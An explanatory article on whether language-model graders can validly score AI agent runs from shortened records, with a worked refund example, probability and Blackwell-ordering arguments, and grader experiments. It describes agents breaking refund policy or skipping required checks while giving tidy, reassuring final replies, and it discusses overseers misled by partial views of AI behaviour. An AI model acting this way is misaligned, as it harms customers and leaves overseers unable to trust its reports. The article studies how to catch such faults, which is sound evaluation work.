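# Whether LLM Graders Can Validly Score Agent Work from Shortened Records

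## What an LLM grader does and what a shortened record leaves out

An AI agent is a language model with access to software tools that let it look up information, edit files, buy things or send messages. A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from the request to the final reply and the state the agent leaves behind. Developers score runs to compare models, catch faults before release and pick out examples for further training. Human experts can do this work, but they are slow and expensive, and a run may have hundreds of steps. So developers often use a second language model, the grader, which reads a record of the run and returns a verdict or a score.

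The fullest record of an agent's work is the transcript. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes it as including every output, tool call, piece of reasoning and intermediate result. Many graders receive less than that, such as the final reply, a list of actions, a summary or a few screenshots. A shortened record is anything less than the full transcript. Whether a score based on a shortened record measures the quality of the work depends on what the record keeps and what question the grader has to answer.

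### One refund and four records of it

An appendix to *LedgerAgent* (2026), a paper on customer-service agents, reproduces a run from the retail part of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated customer. In this run, ordinary software called a "gate" checks each of the agent's proposed changes against the shop's rules before it reaches the database.

The customer, Chen Silva, has received two tablets and wants to return the more expensive one for a refund to a credit card. The agent finds the account by name and postcode, reads the customer's profile and all four orders, and locates a gold tablet at $989.70. It offers a refund to a Mastercard, and the customer agrees. Shop policy forbids this because the customer paid for the order with a gift card, and refunds must go to the original payment method or to a gift card already on the customer's profile. The agent still issues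 the return with the Mastercard as the destination, and the gate stops the call and sends back the reason. The customer complains, then accepts the gift card. The agent reissues the return correctly and tells the customer that the order's status is "return requested" and that $989.70 will go to the gift card. The benchmark gave the run full marks.

The table shows what four records of this run would contain. The summary is an invented example of what a model might write: "The customer wanted to return the more expensive of two tablets. The agent found the order and refunded $989.70 to the gift card on file."

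| Record | What it holds | What a grader cannot establish from it |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | All messages, the look-ups and their results, the blocked call and the reason for the block, the accepted call, the final reply | The state of the database at the end, beyond what the last call returned |
| Action list | Tool names and arguments in order: the look-ups, a return to the Mastercard, a return to the gift card | That the gate blocked the first return; how the customer had paid; what the customer agreed to |
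| Summary | The request, the amount, the destination of the refund | Whether policy allowed that destination; the mistaken offer; the identity check |
| Final reply | Order status, amount, gift card number | Everything before it, and whether the statement is true |

A grader that saw the action list without the tool results might even be misled into counting two refunds for one tablet. Without the gate, the money would have gone to the Mastercard. The final reply would have been just as tidy, and a grader without the order's payment history could not have told that the agent had broken the rule.

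Even the printed version of the run is a shortened record. Its tool results contain only the fields the gate uses, so a reader cannot see the other three items in the order.

### How a grader works

An LLM grader is an ordinary language model with a special prompt. *Model Grading*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes how the institute's evaluation software, Inspect, builds that prompt from four parts: the task as the agent received it, the agent's answer, a criterion, and instructions for the grader. By default, the grader is told to reason step by step and then give a letter that stands for correct or incorrect. A short program stores the last such letter in the grader's text as the grade. If the program finds none, the run stays unscored.

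The criterion is the question about the run, such as whether the agent completed the task or followed the rules. A rubric breaks it into separate statements that the grader can check one at a time. In a sample evaluation of an agent handling a frustrated customer's refund, Anthropic gives the model grader three statements: the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly, and based its response on what the policy look-up returned. Ordinary code checks the rest, including whether the agent verified the customer's identity and kept the refund to $100 or less, and whether the database lists the refund as processed.

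A grader can check the statement about the policy look-up only if it has the result of that look-up. Inspect's default prompt leaves this out because it contains only the original input and the final answer. Developers can include the full message history, or write a function that selects and formats parts of it. The default suits the purpose UK AISI describes, which is grading open-ended answers and facts inside a longer text, but it becomes a problem when a developer uses it unchanged for agent runs.

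You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, express this arrangement as a function:

ŷ = J(x, C)

Here x is the item under evaluation, C is the context supplied with it, J is the grader and ŷ is the verdict. The context may include a rubric, a reference answer, worked examples or partial traces of a run. In this fixed-context setting, x and C are all the evidence the grader has when it gives its verdict, so it can fill a gap only from what the model learned in training.

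The survey describes two kinds of gap. One concerns the state of the world, such as the contents of a file or a database row that the text of the run does not capture. The other concerns outside facts, such as whether a dose that an agent recommended matches current prescribing information. Some graders can fetch this evidence, but a fixed-context grader has to either decide without it or abstain, which means declining to decide. Anthropic recommends allowing abstention by instructing the grader to answer "Unknown" when it doesn't have enough information.

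### Why records get shortened

Length is the most common reason for shortening a record. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Every tool result that enters an agent's history takes up part of that window and adds cost and delay, as *Rethinking Agent Trajectory Compression* (Zhuang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out. A grader that reads the whole history incurs that cost again.

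So developers shorten the records. In one test, *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) had graders score 292 runs by web agents. Each grader received the goal, the web address and action at every step, the agent's reasoning cut to 400 characters, and a text outline of the final page cut to 12,000 characters, but no screenshots.

Other designs change the form of the record as well as its length. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), a test of graders for web agents, includes one grader that reads the agent's thoughts and actions together with the last screen, given either as an image or as a caption written by another model. A second grader reads a language model's descriptions of what changed from each page to the next, instead of the pages themselves. It then rates the run from 1 to 5, with 4 and above counting as success. An error in the descriptions therefore passes directly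 into the score.

In other cases, agent platforms shorten the record before grading by compressing the agent's history while it works. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a service in which Claude replaces older turns of a conversation with a summary, partly to stay inside the context window and partly because response quality falls as a conversation grows. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes another service, which deletes old tool results and old reasoning by rule, without summarizing them. OpenAI's *Compaction* describes a version that starts once the history passes a set number of tokens (word fragments used to measure text length) and produces an encrypted item that an outside grader could not read. Inspect also has compaction, which UK AISI sets to trigger by default at 90% of the context window. These methods need not harm a grade if the developer has stored the original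 messages and gives them to the grader, but they matter when the grader receives the agent's working context instead.

Delegation between agents has a similar effect. A lead agent may hand part of a task to a sub-agent and get back only the result, so its log holds the request and the answer but none of the work in between. *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?* (Sheshanarayana and Goli, 2026) studies this kind of delegation along with bundled operations, where one high-level action stands for several low-level ones, and compacted history. With each form of shortening, graders in the experiments no longer reached some of the correct verdicts they had reached on the original record.

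Privacy is another reason to shorten records. The refund transcript contains a name, a postcode, four orders and two payment methods, and a company may have to remove such details before sending its logs to an outside model. In this run, that would remove the payment history, which the grader needs to judge whether the refund followed policy.

### What can happen to a single field

"Shortened" covers several different operations, and one record may mix them. Zhuang and colleagues work at the level of the single field, such as a status, a file path or the body of a report, and allow four treatments. The payment method of the tablet order can illustrate them:

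- **Kept exactly:** the record gives the original value, gift card 7250692.
- **Summarised:** the record keeps the meaning in shorter form, for example "paid by gift card".
- **Replaced by a pointer:** the record refers to the stored order, where a reader with access can find the value.
- **Dropped:** the record omits the field.

The paper ranks exact retention highest and omission lowest, with summaries and pointers in between. It does not rank those two against each other, because a summary conveys meaning while a pointer gives access. The ranking changes for a fixed-context grader, which cannot follow a pointer and so can learn from it only that a value exists somewhere.

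A second mismatch arises because their system chooses how much of a field to keep based on what the agent still needs for its remaining steps, and may shorten the field once the operations that depend on it are complete. That is sensible for the agent, which has no more use for an order's payment method after the refund has gone through. But a grader needs the field then to decide whether the refund followed policy.

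### Outcome, process and side effects

The evidence a grader needs depends on the criterion. An outcome criterion concerns the final state of the environment. In Anthropic's example, an agent ends by announcing that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. The original τ-bench, which preceded the benchmark in the refund example, also checks the final state. *Counsel* (2026) explains that τ-bench's scoring program compares the final database with a known goal state and checks whether the agent gave the customer required information, such as a price. Neither check requires the whole conversation.

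A process criterion covers how the agent reached its result, which the final state may not show. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents that file the same bank dispute, but only one gives the customer a notice that US banking rules require in that case. The two dispute records are identical. The benchmark therefore grades outcome from the final state and process from the log of the conversation and tool calls, over 120 tasks in six regulated fields such as banking and insurance. Across 840 runs by seven models, 69.3% passed on outcome but only 13.8% passed on both, so about four in five of the runs that passed on outcome failed at least one process requirement.

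Strict marking accounts for part of that gap, since one failed finding of any severity fails the whole process grade. The paper adds that a failure against its checklist is not a finding of illegality. Still, no grader could have found these failures from the final state alone.

Anthropic, by contrast, generally advises developers to grade what the agent produced rather than the path it took, because agents often find valid routes that the test's designers did not foresee. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Anthropic objects to tests that demand a fixed sequence of tool calls, whereas most of the process requirements in CXBench are duties owed to the customer. A developer needs the conversation to check whether the agent met those duties.

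Side effects are changes that nobody asked for. Lù and colleagues had experts judge whether an agent succeeded and, separately, whether it took unnecessary actions that could lead to unintended effects. Their example is an agent that buys several irrelevant products when the user wanted one. To rule out side effects, a grader needs to see every action that changed something, or a comparison of the whole environment before and after. In the refund run, checking only the tablet order would miss an accidental change to one of the other three orders.

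Graders do poorly at detecting side effects. In the test with shortened web records in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, the general language models used as graders had F1 scores between 27% and 34% on side effects. F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of cases found. On whether the agent had repeated itself uselessly, all graders scored between 84% and 90%. Only 19 of the runs had side effects, so the side-effect scores are rough. Because all the graders worked from the same shortened record, the comparison cannot separate the effect of the cuts from the difficulty of the question.

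### Reliability, validity and error rates

Two terms from educational testing, reliability and validity, help in judging a grader. *The black box of AI assessment*, an article by Christodoulou and Wheadon on marking school essays, explains that a test is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if the result measures what it is meant to measure. Different markers would agree closely on the score for a ten-word spelling test, but that score is a poor measure of how well a pupil writes. An AI marker that only measured the length of essays would give highly reproducible scores that were no more informative.

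A grader of agents can have the same defect. One that passed every final reply reporting a completed refund would be perfectly consistent. Reliability is also easier to improve than validity. UK AISI warns that grades for borderline answers can change from one grading to the next under common default settings, and describes remedies such as reducing the model's randomness or taking a majority vote of several graders. These steps make the verdict more consistent but add no evidence. Three graders without the order's payment history are no better able than one to check whether the refund went through.

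To measure validity, an evaluator compares the grader's verdicts with a trusted reference, such as labels from human experts. The simplest measure is raw agreement, but it can make a poor grader look good when faults are rare. If 10 of 100 runs are faulty and the grader flags 2 of the faulty runs and nothing else, it agrees with the reference on those 2 runs and the 90 sound ones, so agreement is 92%. But its detection rate, the share of faulty runs it flags, is 20%. Its false-alarm rate, the share of sound runs it flags, is zero.

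Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the reference labels, 10% of the runs are faulty, and the grader marks 2% as faulty. If the two sets of labels were unrelated, both would mark a run as faulty 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.2% of the time, and both would pass it 0.90 × 0.98 = 88.2% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 88.4%. Observed agreement is 92%, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.884) / (1 − 0.884), or about 0.31, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

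The next table sets this grader beside three others, also constructed, on the same 100 runs.

| What the grader flags | Agreement | Kappa | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 faulty runs, no sound ones | 92% | 0.31 | 20% | 0% |
| Nothing | 90% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| All 10 faulty runs and 8 sound ones | 92% | 0.67 | 100% | 9% |
| All 10 faulty runs and 28 sound ones | 72% | 0.31 | 100% | 31% |

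A grader that passes everything without reading it reaches 90% agreement, but its kappa is zero. Kappa doesn't show which kind of error a grader makes, however. The first and last graders have the same kappa, yet one misses most of the faults while the other finds them all and raises 28 false alarms. A company deciding whether an agent is safe to release would distrust these graders for very different reasons, and it needs separate detection and false-alarm rates to tell them apart.

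## What a shortened record can and cannot support

Developers who shorten a record hope the grader will still reach the verdicts it would have reached from the full transcript. If a program or a model writes the shortened record from the transcript alone, probability theory implies that no reader of the shortened record can be more accurate than an ideal reader of the transcript. The shortened record supports the same accuracy for some criteria but not for others.

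### The inequality and its proof

Let Y be the correct verdict on a run under some criterion, such as "faulty" or "sound". Let R be the full transcript and S the shortened record. The writer of S has access to the run only through R, but may make random choices, as language models do.

A reader who wants to be right as often as possible gives whichever verdict is most probable in light of the record. The chance of being right on that record is then the highest of the posterior probabilities, which are the probabilities of the verdicts once the reader has seen it. Averaging this number over all runs gives the best achievable accuracy. With E for the average, the claim is:

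E[ max_y P(Y = y | S) ] ≤ E[ max_y P(Y = y | R) ]

To prove it, start from the fact that someone who already has R learns nothing more about Y from S, because S comes from R alone. The probability of a verdict given S is therefore an average of its probabilities given the various transcripts that could have led to S:

P(Y = y | S) = E[ P(Y = y | R) | S ]

The maximum of several averages is never larger than the average of the maxima. This is a case of Jensen's inequality, which holds for every convex function, and the maximum is convex:

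max_y E[ P(Y = y | R) | S ] ≤ E[ max_y P(Y = y | R) | S ]

Averaging both sides over all shortened records gives the claim.

Shortening lowers the best accuracy a grader can reach only when it gives the same summary to transcripts that should get different verdicts. Suppose two transcripts are equally common, and the probability of a fault is 90% given one and 10% given the other. A grader that reads the transcripts does best by flagging the first and passing the second, and is right 90% of the time. If both transcripts are shortened to the same summary, the probability of a fault given that summary is 50%, so a grader that reads only the summary is right half the time whichever verdict it gives. If the 10% were instead 60%, the grader would do best to flag both transcripts, and it would be right 75% of the time whether it read the transcripts or the shared summary.

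*Coarse-graining and the Blackwell order* (2017) supports the same conclusion with an argument that needs almost no mathematics. In grading, anyone who has the transcript could write the summary and then decide as the best reader of summaries would, so having the transcript can't leave them worse off than having only the summary.

### Blackwell's theorem

Accuracy counts a missed fault and a false alarm as equally bad, but a developer may consider one worse than the other. A developer who wants to flag a run only if it has more than a 70% chance of being faulty would flag the 90% transcript and pass the 60% one. The shared summary puts both at 75%, so the developer would flag both, and the accuracy figure doesn't show this loss.

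The general result, which covers every such weighting of errors, comes from the statistician David Blackwell. In *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), he used "experiment" for any source of observations whose probabilities depend on an unknown state. The record of a run fits this description, with "faulty" and "sound" as the states. He called one experiment sufficient for another if someone who doesn't know the state could process the first experiment's results, with random choices allowed, into results that have the same probabilities as the second's in every state. Later writers call the processed version a garbling of the original. A summary that a model writes from a transcript is a garbling of the transcript.

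Blackwell also defined one experiment as more informative than another if, for any set of actions and losses, a decision-maker can use it to attain any expected losses attainable with the other. He proved that an experiment is always more informative than its garblings. For an ideal reader, then, no weighting of missed faults against false alarms can make the summary a better record than the full one.

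The converse also holds, so an experiment that is more informative than another must be sufficient for it. Blackwell proved this in 1951 for two states, which covers the case where work is either faulty or sound, but left open whether it holds for more than two. In *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953), he credited Sherman and Stein with the proof for experiments with finitely many outcomes and proved it without that restriction.

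This converse means that developers can't rank all shortened records from best to worst. As *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains, the theorem yields only a partial order. If neither of two records is a garbling of the other, each is better for some decision. In the tablet refund, a grader checking whether the agent consulted the order needs the action list, because the final reply includes none of the agent's look-ups. A grader checking whether the customer learned the amount needs the reply, because the action list leaves out what the agent told the customer.

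### The limit on detection

Detection and false-alarm rates obey a similar limit. For each possible record s, let p(s) be the share of faulty runs that produce it and q(s) the share of sound runs that do. Flagging that record adds p(s) to the detection rate and q(s) to the false-alarm rate. To make the gap between the two rates as large as possible, a grader should flag every record that is more common among faulty runs than among sound ones, and no others. The gap is then:

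max (detection rate − false-alarm rate) = ½ Σ | p(s) − q(s) |

The right-hand side is the total variation distance between the distributions of records from faulty and sound runs. It is 0 when each record is equally common in both groups, and 1 when no record occurs in both. A rule that flags runs with some randomness can't exceed this limit either, because it is an average of fixed rules.

*DOCTOR* (2021), a paper on detecting misclassification, proves the same identity in terms of errors. Under the best rule, the rates of missed cases and false alarms add up to 1 minus the total variation distance. Some error is therefore unavoidable unless the two groups have essentially no records in common, as *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) notes for statistical tests in general. Shortening cannot increase the distance, because anyone with the full transcripts could shorten them and apply the same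 flagging rule.

If faulty and sound runs produce identical records, a grader that sees only those records will flag both at the same expected rate, however capable the model. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, states this for pairs of runs. The study takes correct runs by agents working in electronic health records and plants one error in a copy of each. Paired discrimination is the share of faulty copies that a grader flags minus the share of correct originals that it flags. If the planted error doesn't change the record given to the grader, the expected paired discrimination is zero for any grader whose verdict depends only on that record. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, makes the same point about refunds that skip an eligibility check and whose replies match those of correct runs byte for byte.

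### One hundred refunds

Suppose an agent issues a refund in each of 100 runs but skips a required eligibility check in 20 of them. It ends every run by telling the customer that the refund is on its way. The table compares how well several graders identify the 20 runs without the check.

| What the grader sees | What it does | Accuracy | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
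| Reply only | Passes everything | 80% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Reply only | Flags everything | 20% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Reply only | Flags one run in five at random | 68% | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Reply and an unreliable line about the check | Flags runs without the line | 91% | 75% | 5% | 70 points |
| Reply and an accurate line about the check | Flags runs where the check did not run | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100 points |

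A grader that sees only the reply is most accurate when it passes all 100 runs. It is then right 80% of the time but detects no faults. Weighting the errors differently changes the best policy without helping the grader tell faulty runs from sound ones. If a missed fault counts nine times as much as a false alarm, passing every run gives a total penalty of 180 and flagging every run gives 80, so the best policy is to flag them all. The detection and false-alarm rates are then both 100%, so the gap between them is still zero.

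Full detection is restored by adding one accurate line that says whether the check ran. For this criterion, the reply plus that line works as well as a transcript of several hundred steps.

A summariser writes the unreliable line, "eligibility confirmed", for 76 of the 80 sound runs and, wrongly, for 5 of the 20 faulty ones. A grader that flags every run without the line catches 15 of the faulty runs (75%) and raises 4 false alarms among the sound ones (5%). The total variation distance between the records of sound and faulty runs is 0.70, so a better model or prompt could not widen the gap between these two rates beyond 70 percentage points using these records.

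### Sufficiency depends on the criterion

Whether a record is sufficient depends on the question. If the developer had asked whether the agent refunded the right amount, the line about the eligibility check would have been useless.

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, put this as a formal condition. They write w for the material an output had to respect, y for the output, and a(y, w) for whether the output is acceptable. A shortening h meets their standard if the following holds for any output y and any two versions of the material, w and w′:

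if a(y, w) ≠ a(y, w′), then h(w) ≠ h(w′)

Shortening may merge two situations only if every output deserves the same verdict in both. This still allows it to discard a great deal. In the paper's example of an inadequate record, an assistant was asked about the cost of adding a second floor to a house. It retrieved three passages and replied that they did not settle the cost, although one gave a price range per square foot. A grader given only the answer found nothing wrong in three separate attempts, but flagged the answer once it was given the passages. Without them, it could not tell whether the passages were silent on cost, which would have made the answer right, or gave a price.

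A summary of the tablet refund that omits the payment method fails the condition in the same way, because it would read identically whether the customer paid by gift card or Mastercard.

Two records can also be compared on a single question. Pruss (2025) counts one experiment as at least as good as another for a question if it does at least as well under every proper scoring rule, meaning every rule that gives the best expected score for stating a probability honestly. He traces the mathematics to Blackwell's 1953 paper. This comparison suits graders that report the probability of a fault instead of a letter grade.

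When a rubric has several criteria, the shortened record must meet the condition for each one. A developer who grades from summaries and then deletes the transcripts may also be unable to answer later questions. For example, a summary about eligibility and amounts won't show whether the agent read orders it had no reason to open.

### An ideal reader and a real grader

The inequality sets a limit on graders but does not predict how close they come to it. Kumar and colleagues, at the company Hosho, recorded 83 testable predictions before their experiments. Of the 81 they tested, 50 went in the predicted direction, but only 32 met their numerical threshold. Most of the quantitative predictions they had derived from theory failed.

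Real graders miss things that are in the record. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for autonomous agents, gave a grader built on Gemini 3 Flash the full conversation, including every tool call, and the source code of the benchmark's own grading program. Over more than 2,000 runs, the grader missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that the program had caught by matching rules against the parameters of tool calls. When the grader also received the server's audit logs, it missed the same 12 and raised two more false alarms. The test covered few violations and only one grader model, but it shows that a fuller record need not produce better verdicts. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, failed more severely. When Mohammadi gave it every step of simulated refund runs and told it to check each one, it flagged 397 of 400 runs, including all 100 correct ones.

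A good summary can therefore help a real grader even though it adds no information about the run. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines a measure of information that accounts for what the observer can compute. By this measure, processing can create information, which is impossible under the standard one. For example, an encrypted log may contain everything a grader needs, but a grader without the key can't use it. Decrypting the log makes it usable without adding content. A summary that picks the eligibility check out of 300 steps helps in a similar way, to a lesser degree. *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017) notes that processing can reduce noise and make a computation tractable but can't replace missing data.

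Suppose an ideal reader would be right on every transcript and on 91% of summaries. A real grader might be right on only 80% of the transcripts, because it overlooks steps in the middle, but on 88% of the summaries. This is consistent with the inequality, and in experiments by Kumar and colleagues, about a tenth of the source text was almost as useful as all of it. The distinction between real and ideal readers also helps a developer decide what to fix. A better model or prompt can bring a real grader closer to the ideal reader, but only a fuller record can raise the ideal reader's accuracy.

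The ideal reader also knows how the summariser behaves. In the example with the unreliable line, 15 of the 19 runs without the line are faulty, because this summariser usually mentions a check that ran. If it seldom mentioned checks, a missing line would be very weak evidence of a fault. A grader that doesn't know how often the summariser leaves things out can't tell how much weight to give an omission.

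Even knowing exactly what evaluators can't see may not be enough to infer from their feedback what counts as good behaviour. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied training on feedback from people who observe only part of what an AI system does. They proved that, even with this knowledge, different accounts of good behaviour can produce exactly the same feedback. In one of their examples, a system that is optimal under an account compatible with the feedback does badly under the true one. In a small proof of concept, however, accounting for the evaluators' limited view improved performance.

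### Summaries that add evidence

The proof depends on S coming from R alone. A summariser that reruns the agent's tests, opens the finished file or queries the database breaks this condition, and its summary can support better verdicts than the transcript. In the tablet refund case, a summariser that looked up the order afterwards could report whether the return was in the database, which the transcript doesn't show. For this reason, Mohammadi's zero result excludes graders with access to tools, retrieval or the state of the environment.

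The condition also fails if the summariser works from a fuller log than the transcript being compared, such as one that includes the agent's reasoning. In both cases, the inequality holds again once the source includes the extra material. For example, a summary of the transcript and the test results can't support more than the two together. A summary that mentions passing tests adds no evidence if the summariser copied the claim from the agent's reply.

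### Guessing from base rates

A grader's general knowledge from training can also help it interpret a record. For example, a grader that knows the usual dose of a drug can catch a dangerous one if the record states the dose. But general knowledge can't establish whether a particular agent ran a particular check.

Kumar and colleagues describe world knowledge as a partial and unreliable second channel. In one of their tests, three graders judged whether a document supported a set of claims. Their balanced accuracy (the average of the detection rate and the share of sound items passed) was between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it, where 0.5 is chance.

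A grader can appear to detect faults when it only flags the kinds of runs that tend to go wrong. In a variant of the 100-refund example, the replies show whether each refund was above or below $500. The agent skipped the check on 16 of the 50 refunds above $500 and on 4 of the 50 below. A grader that flags every refund above $500 catches 16 of the 20 faulty runs, a detection rate of 80%, and wrongly flags 34 of the 80 sound ones, a false-alarm rate of 42.5%. The gap of 37.5 points is real, because refund size and fault are related in this set of runs. But the grader would have flagged the same 16 refunds if the agent had run the check, so its paired discrimination is zero. A company could reasonably use refund size to choose which runs to audit, but not to decide that an agent had broken a rule.

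Ghafouri's experiment includes a case of such guessing, in which six graders saw only the task and the agent's final answer. Between them, they flagged 89% of the planted errors with the highest potential for harm, a group of 12 that were mostly tenfold errors in medication doses. None of these errors had changed the final answer. The graders also flagged 56% of the correct runs, and their paired discrimination across all the errors that left the answer unchanged was −0.01.

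## What a judge must know and be able to do

The ideal reader in the probability argument draws every correct inference a record allows. Real graders, like people, fall short of that. Philosophers and education researchers have long asked what makes one person a better judge of work than another, and their answers suggest what developers should check before trusting a grader.

### Hume's good critic

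In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), the philosopher David Hume names five qualities of a good critic. A critic with delicacy notices small features even among many others. Practice sharpens this perception, and comparison with other works teaches how much praise or blame a feature deserves. A critic free from prejudice considers only the work and sets aside, say, a friendship with its author. Good sense lets the critic see how the parts fit together and whether the whole serves its purpose, such as persuading in a speech or instructing in a history.

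Hume illustrates delicacy with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a large cask. Both call it good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a taste of iron. People laugh at them until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong at the bottom. Hume says the men's palates would have been just as fine if the cask had stayed full, but they would have found it harder to convince anyone. Evaluators can get similar evidence about a grader by planting a known error in a run, as Ghafouri did with the health records, and checking whether the grader finds it.

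Although Hume was writing about beauty and most criteria for agent work concern facts, he held that prejudice spoils judgement on factual questions too. Spotting one bad step among many good ones also takes something like what he called delicacy.

### Judging from a report

Hume also thought that critics should go through an important work more than once before judging it. A grader with only a summary has not gone through the work at all, and philosophers of art have argued at length over whether anyone can judge a work without doing so.

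*The Acquaintance Principle* quotes the best-known statement of the strict view, from Richard Wollheim's *Art and Its Objects* (1980). Wollheim wrote that judgements of aesthetic value "must be based on first-hand experience of their objects" and that one person can pass them to another only within very narrow limits. Nanay contrasts this with ordinary testimony in *Acquaintance Principle, imagination, and mental imagery*. A neighbour's word is a good enough reason to believe that her new car is red but, on Wollheim's principle, not to judge that it is beautiful.

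Many philosophers reply that testimony can convey aesthetic knowledge, and that seeing the work is better only because it provides other things besides that knowledge. Some critics of the acquaintance principle point to conceptual art, where a description may be enough for a judge. *In Defence of the Acquaintance Principle in Aesthetics* (Sauchelli, 2023) defends a version of the principle against such cases. *The Acquaintance Principle* argues that the principle is more plausible in some domains than in others.

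The items in a grader's rubric divide the same way. A grader can learn from a reliable summary that a customer paid by gift card, which is a fact like the colour of the car. Whether the agent showed empathy is closer to the beauty of the car. The grader needs the agent's own words to judge that, because if it has only a summary that calls the agent "empathetic", it can do little more than repeat the summariser's verdict.

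In *Aesthetic Acquaintance*, Lopes adds images as a third way of knowing a thing, besides encountering it directly and hearing about it. Screenshots and verbatim tool results resemble images in that they may be incomplete but have not been paraphrased.

### Standards and expertise

In education research, D. Royce Sadler argued in 1989 that students can improve their work only if they have a concept of the standard they are aiming for and can compare their own performance with it. He thought that they learn this largely by evaluating work themselves, because teachers cannot put everything they know about quality into words. Tai and colleagues (2018) use the term "evaluative judgement" for the resulting ability to decide how good one's own or other people's work is. It has two parts, understanding what quality consists of and applying that understanding to a particular piece of work. A grader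 could fail at either part, by being unable to apply its rubric or by carefully applying the wrong one.

*Rethinking Expertise* (2007), by the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans, distinguishes contributory expertise, the ability to do a field's work, from interactional expertise, which is fluency in the field's language. A person can gain interactional expertise without practising the field, by spending a long time among its practitioners. A judge with this fluency might therefore be able to assess work that he or she could not produce. Language models learn from enormous amounts of practitioners' writing, which may make them seem suited to this role. A developer still has to test separately whether a model can tell good work from bad, because a model can use a field's vocabulary correctly without having that ability.

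### Five conditions for a grader

Together, these accounts suggest five conditions that a developer can test. The last, that a judge should notice when they lack something, comes from Hume's remark that unpractised judges give their verdicts with hesitation. The table applies the conditions to the tablet refund.

| Condition | What it requires in the tablet refund | Effect of a shortened record |
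|---|---|---|
| Grasp of the standard | Knowing which refund destinations the shop allows | Conceals a failure |
| Ability to discriminate | Noticing that the first return named a Mastercard | Conceals a failure |
| Access to the relevant evidence | Seeing how the customer paid | Damages it directly |
| Freedom from distorting preferences | Not rewarding a long or polished reply | Conceals a failure and may make it matter more |
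| Recognition of missing evidence | Noticing that the payment method is absent | Damages it when the record gives no sign of the gap |

A shortened record can hide a grader's incompetence, because competent and incompetent graders may give the same verdict on it. In the example of the 100 refunds, suppose one grader knows the eligibility check is required and another doesn't. If both see only the final replies and pass every run, their scores are the same, and the developer can't tell them apart until the graders see whether the check ran.

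The fifth condition depends on how the developer shortens the record. A pointer at least shows the grader that something was left out, but if the developer drops the field altogether, the grader has to know enough about refunds to notice that it's missing.

Shortening can also remove the text of the standard, when the shop's policy is in the agent's instructions and the developer cuts them. Kumar and colleagues gave a grader various combinations of four inputs and found that evidence and requirements help a grader in different ways. The source material accounted for the whole gain in detection, raising the share of errors found by 32 percentage points. A statement of the requirements did most to reduce false alarms, lowering them by 3.59 per error-free answer. Their advance prediction for this experiment failed, so the pattern needs to be replicated on other tasks.

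In tests, a stronger model did not make up for missing evidence. On answers written from retrieved passages, the most capable of three graders had an F1 score of 0.217 without the passages, while a mid-priced grader scored 0.336 with them. The evidence also has to be the right evidence. Supplying a plausible but wrong document of the same length raised false alarms from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer.

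### Can a grader judge what it cannot do?

Developers usually want to grade agents on difficult tasks, which the grader may be unable to do itself. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this matters. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with worked answers, arranged in 80 two-part conversations. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an older benchmark, MT-Bench. GPT-4 had written the reference answers to those 40, and the researchers corrected the 15 that were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning.

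Six models answered all the questions, producing 1,200 responses. Each response received three human marks, and the finance experts marked the finance answers. A response with any wrong part counted as wrong. The researchers left out the 14% of cases on which the markers reached no clear verdict. Five of the six models then graded the responses. Because people had marked those models' own answers, the researchers could compare how well each model graded responses to questions it had answered correctly with how well it graded responses to questions it had got wrong.

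The table gives Cohen's kappa between each grader and the human markers when the grader marked one response at a time. In the "own answer" column, the grader first wrote an answer and then used it as the reference.

| Grader | Question it got right, no reference | Question it got right, expert reference | Question it got wrong, no reference | Question it got wrong, own answer | Question it got wrong, expert reference |
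|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

Without a reference answer, the five graders' mean kappa was 0.42 on questions they had answered correctly themselves and 0.12 on the rest. With an expert's answer as the reference, it rose to 0.59 on the questions they had answered correctly and 0.65 on the rest.

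Agreement recovered with the reference even though the responses stayed the same. This is evidence against the explanation that the questions a model gets wrong produce answers that are hard for anyone to mark. The margins of error are wide, up to 0.14 either way, and all the graders date from 2024. Newer models can answer more of these questions, but developers also give newer agents harder work.

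The reference helped mainly because it was correct. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the graders reached an overall kappa of 0.69 when given human references, 0.61 when given GPT-4o's answers after people had verified them, and 0.46 when given no reference. When given human references edited to have a wrong final answer, their kappa fell to 0.21. The graders occasionally detected the mistake and overruled the reference, but they mostly rejected correct responses that disagreed with it.

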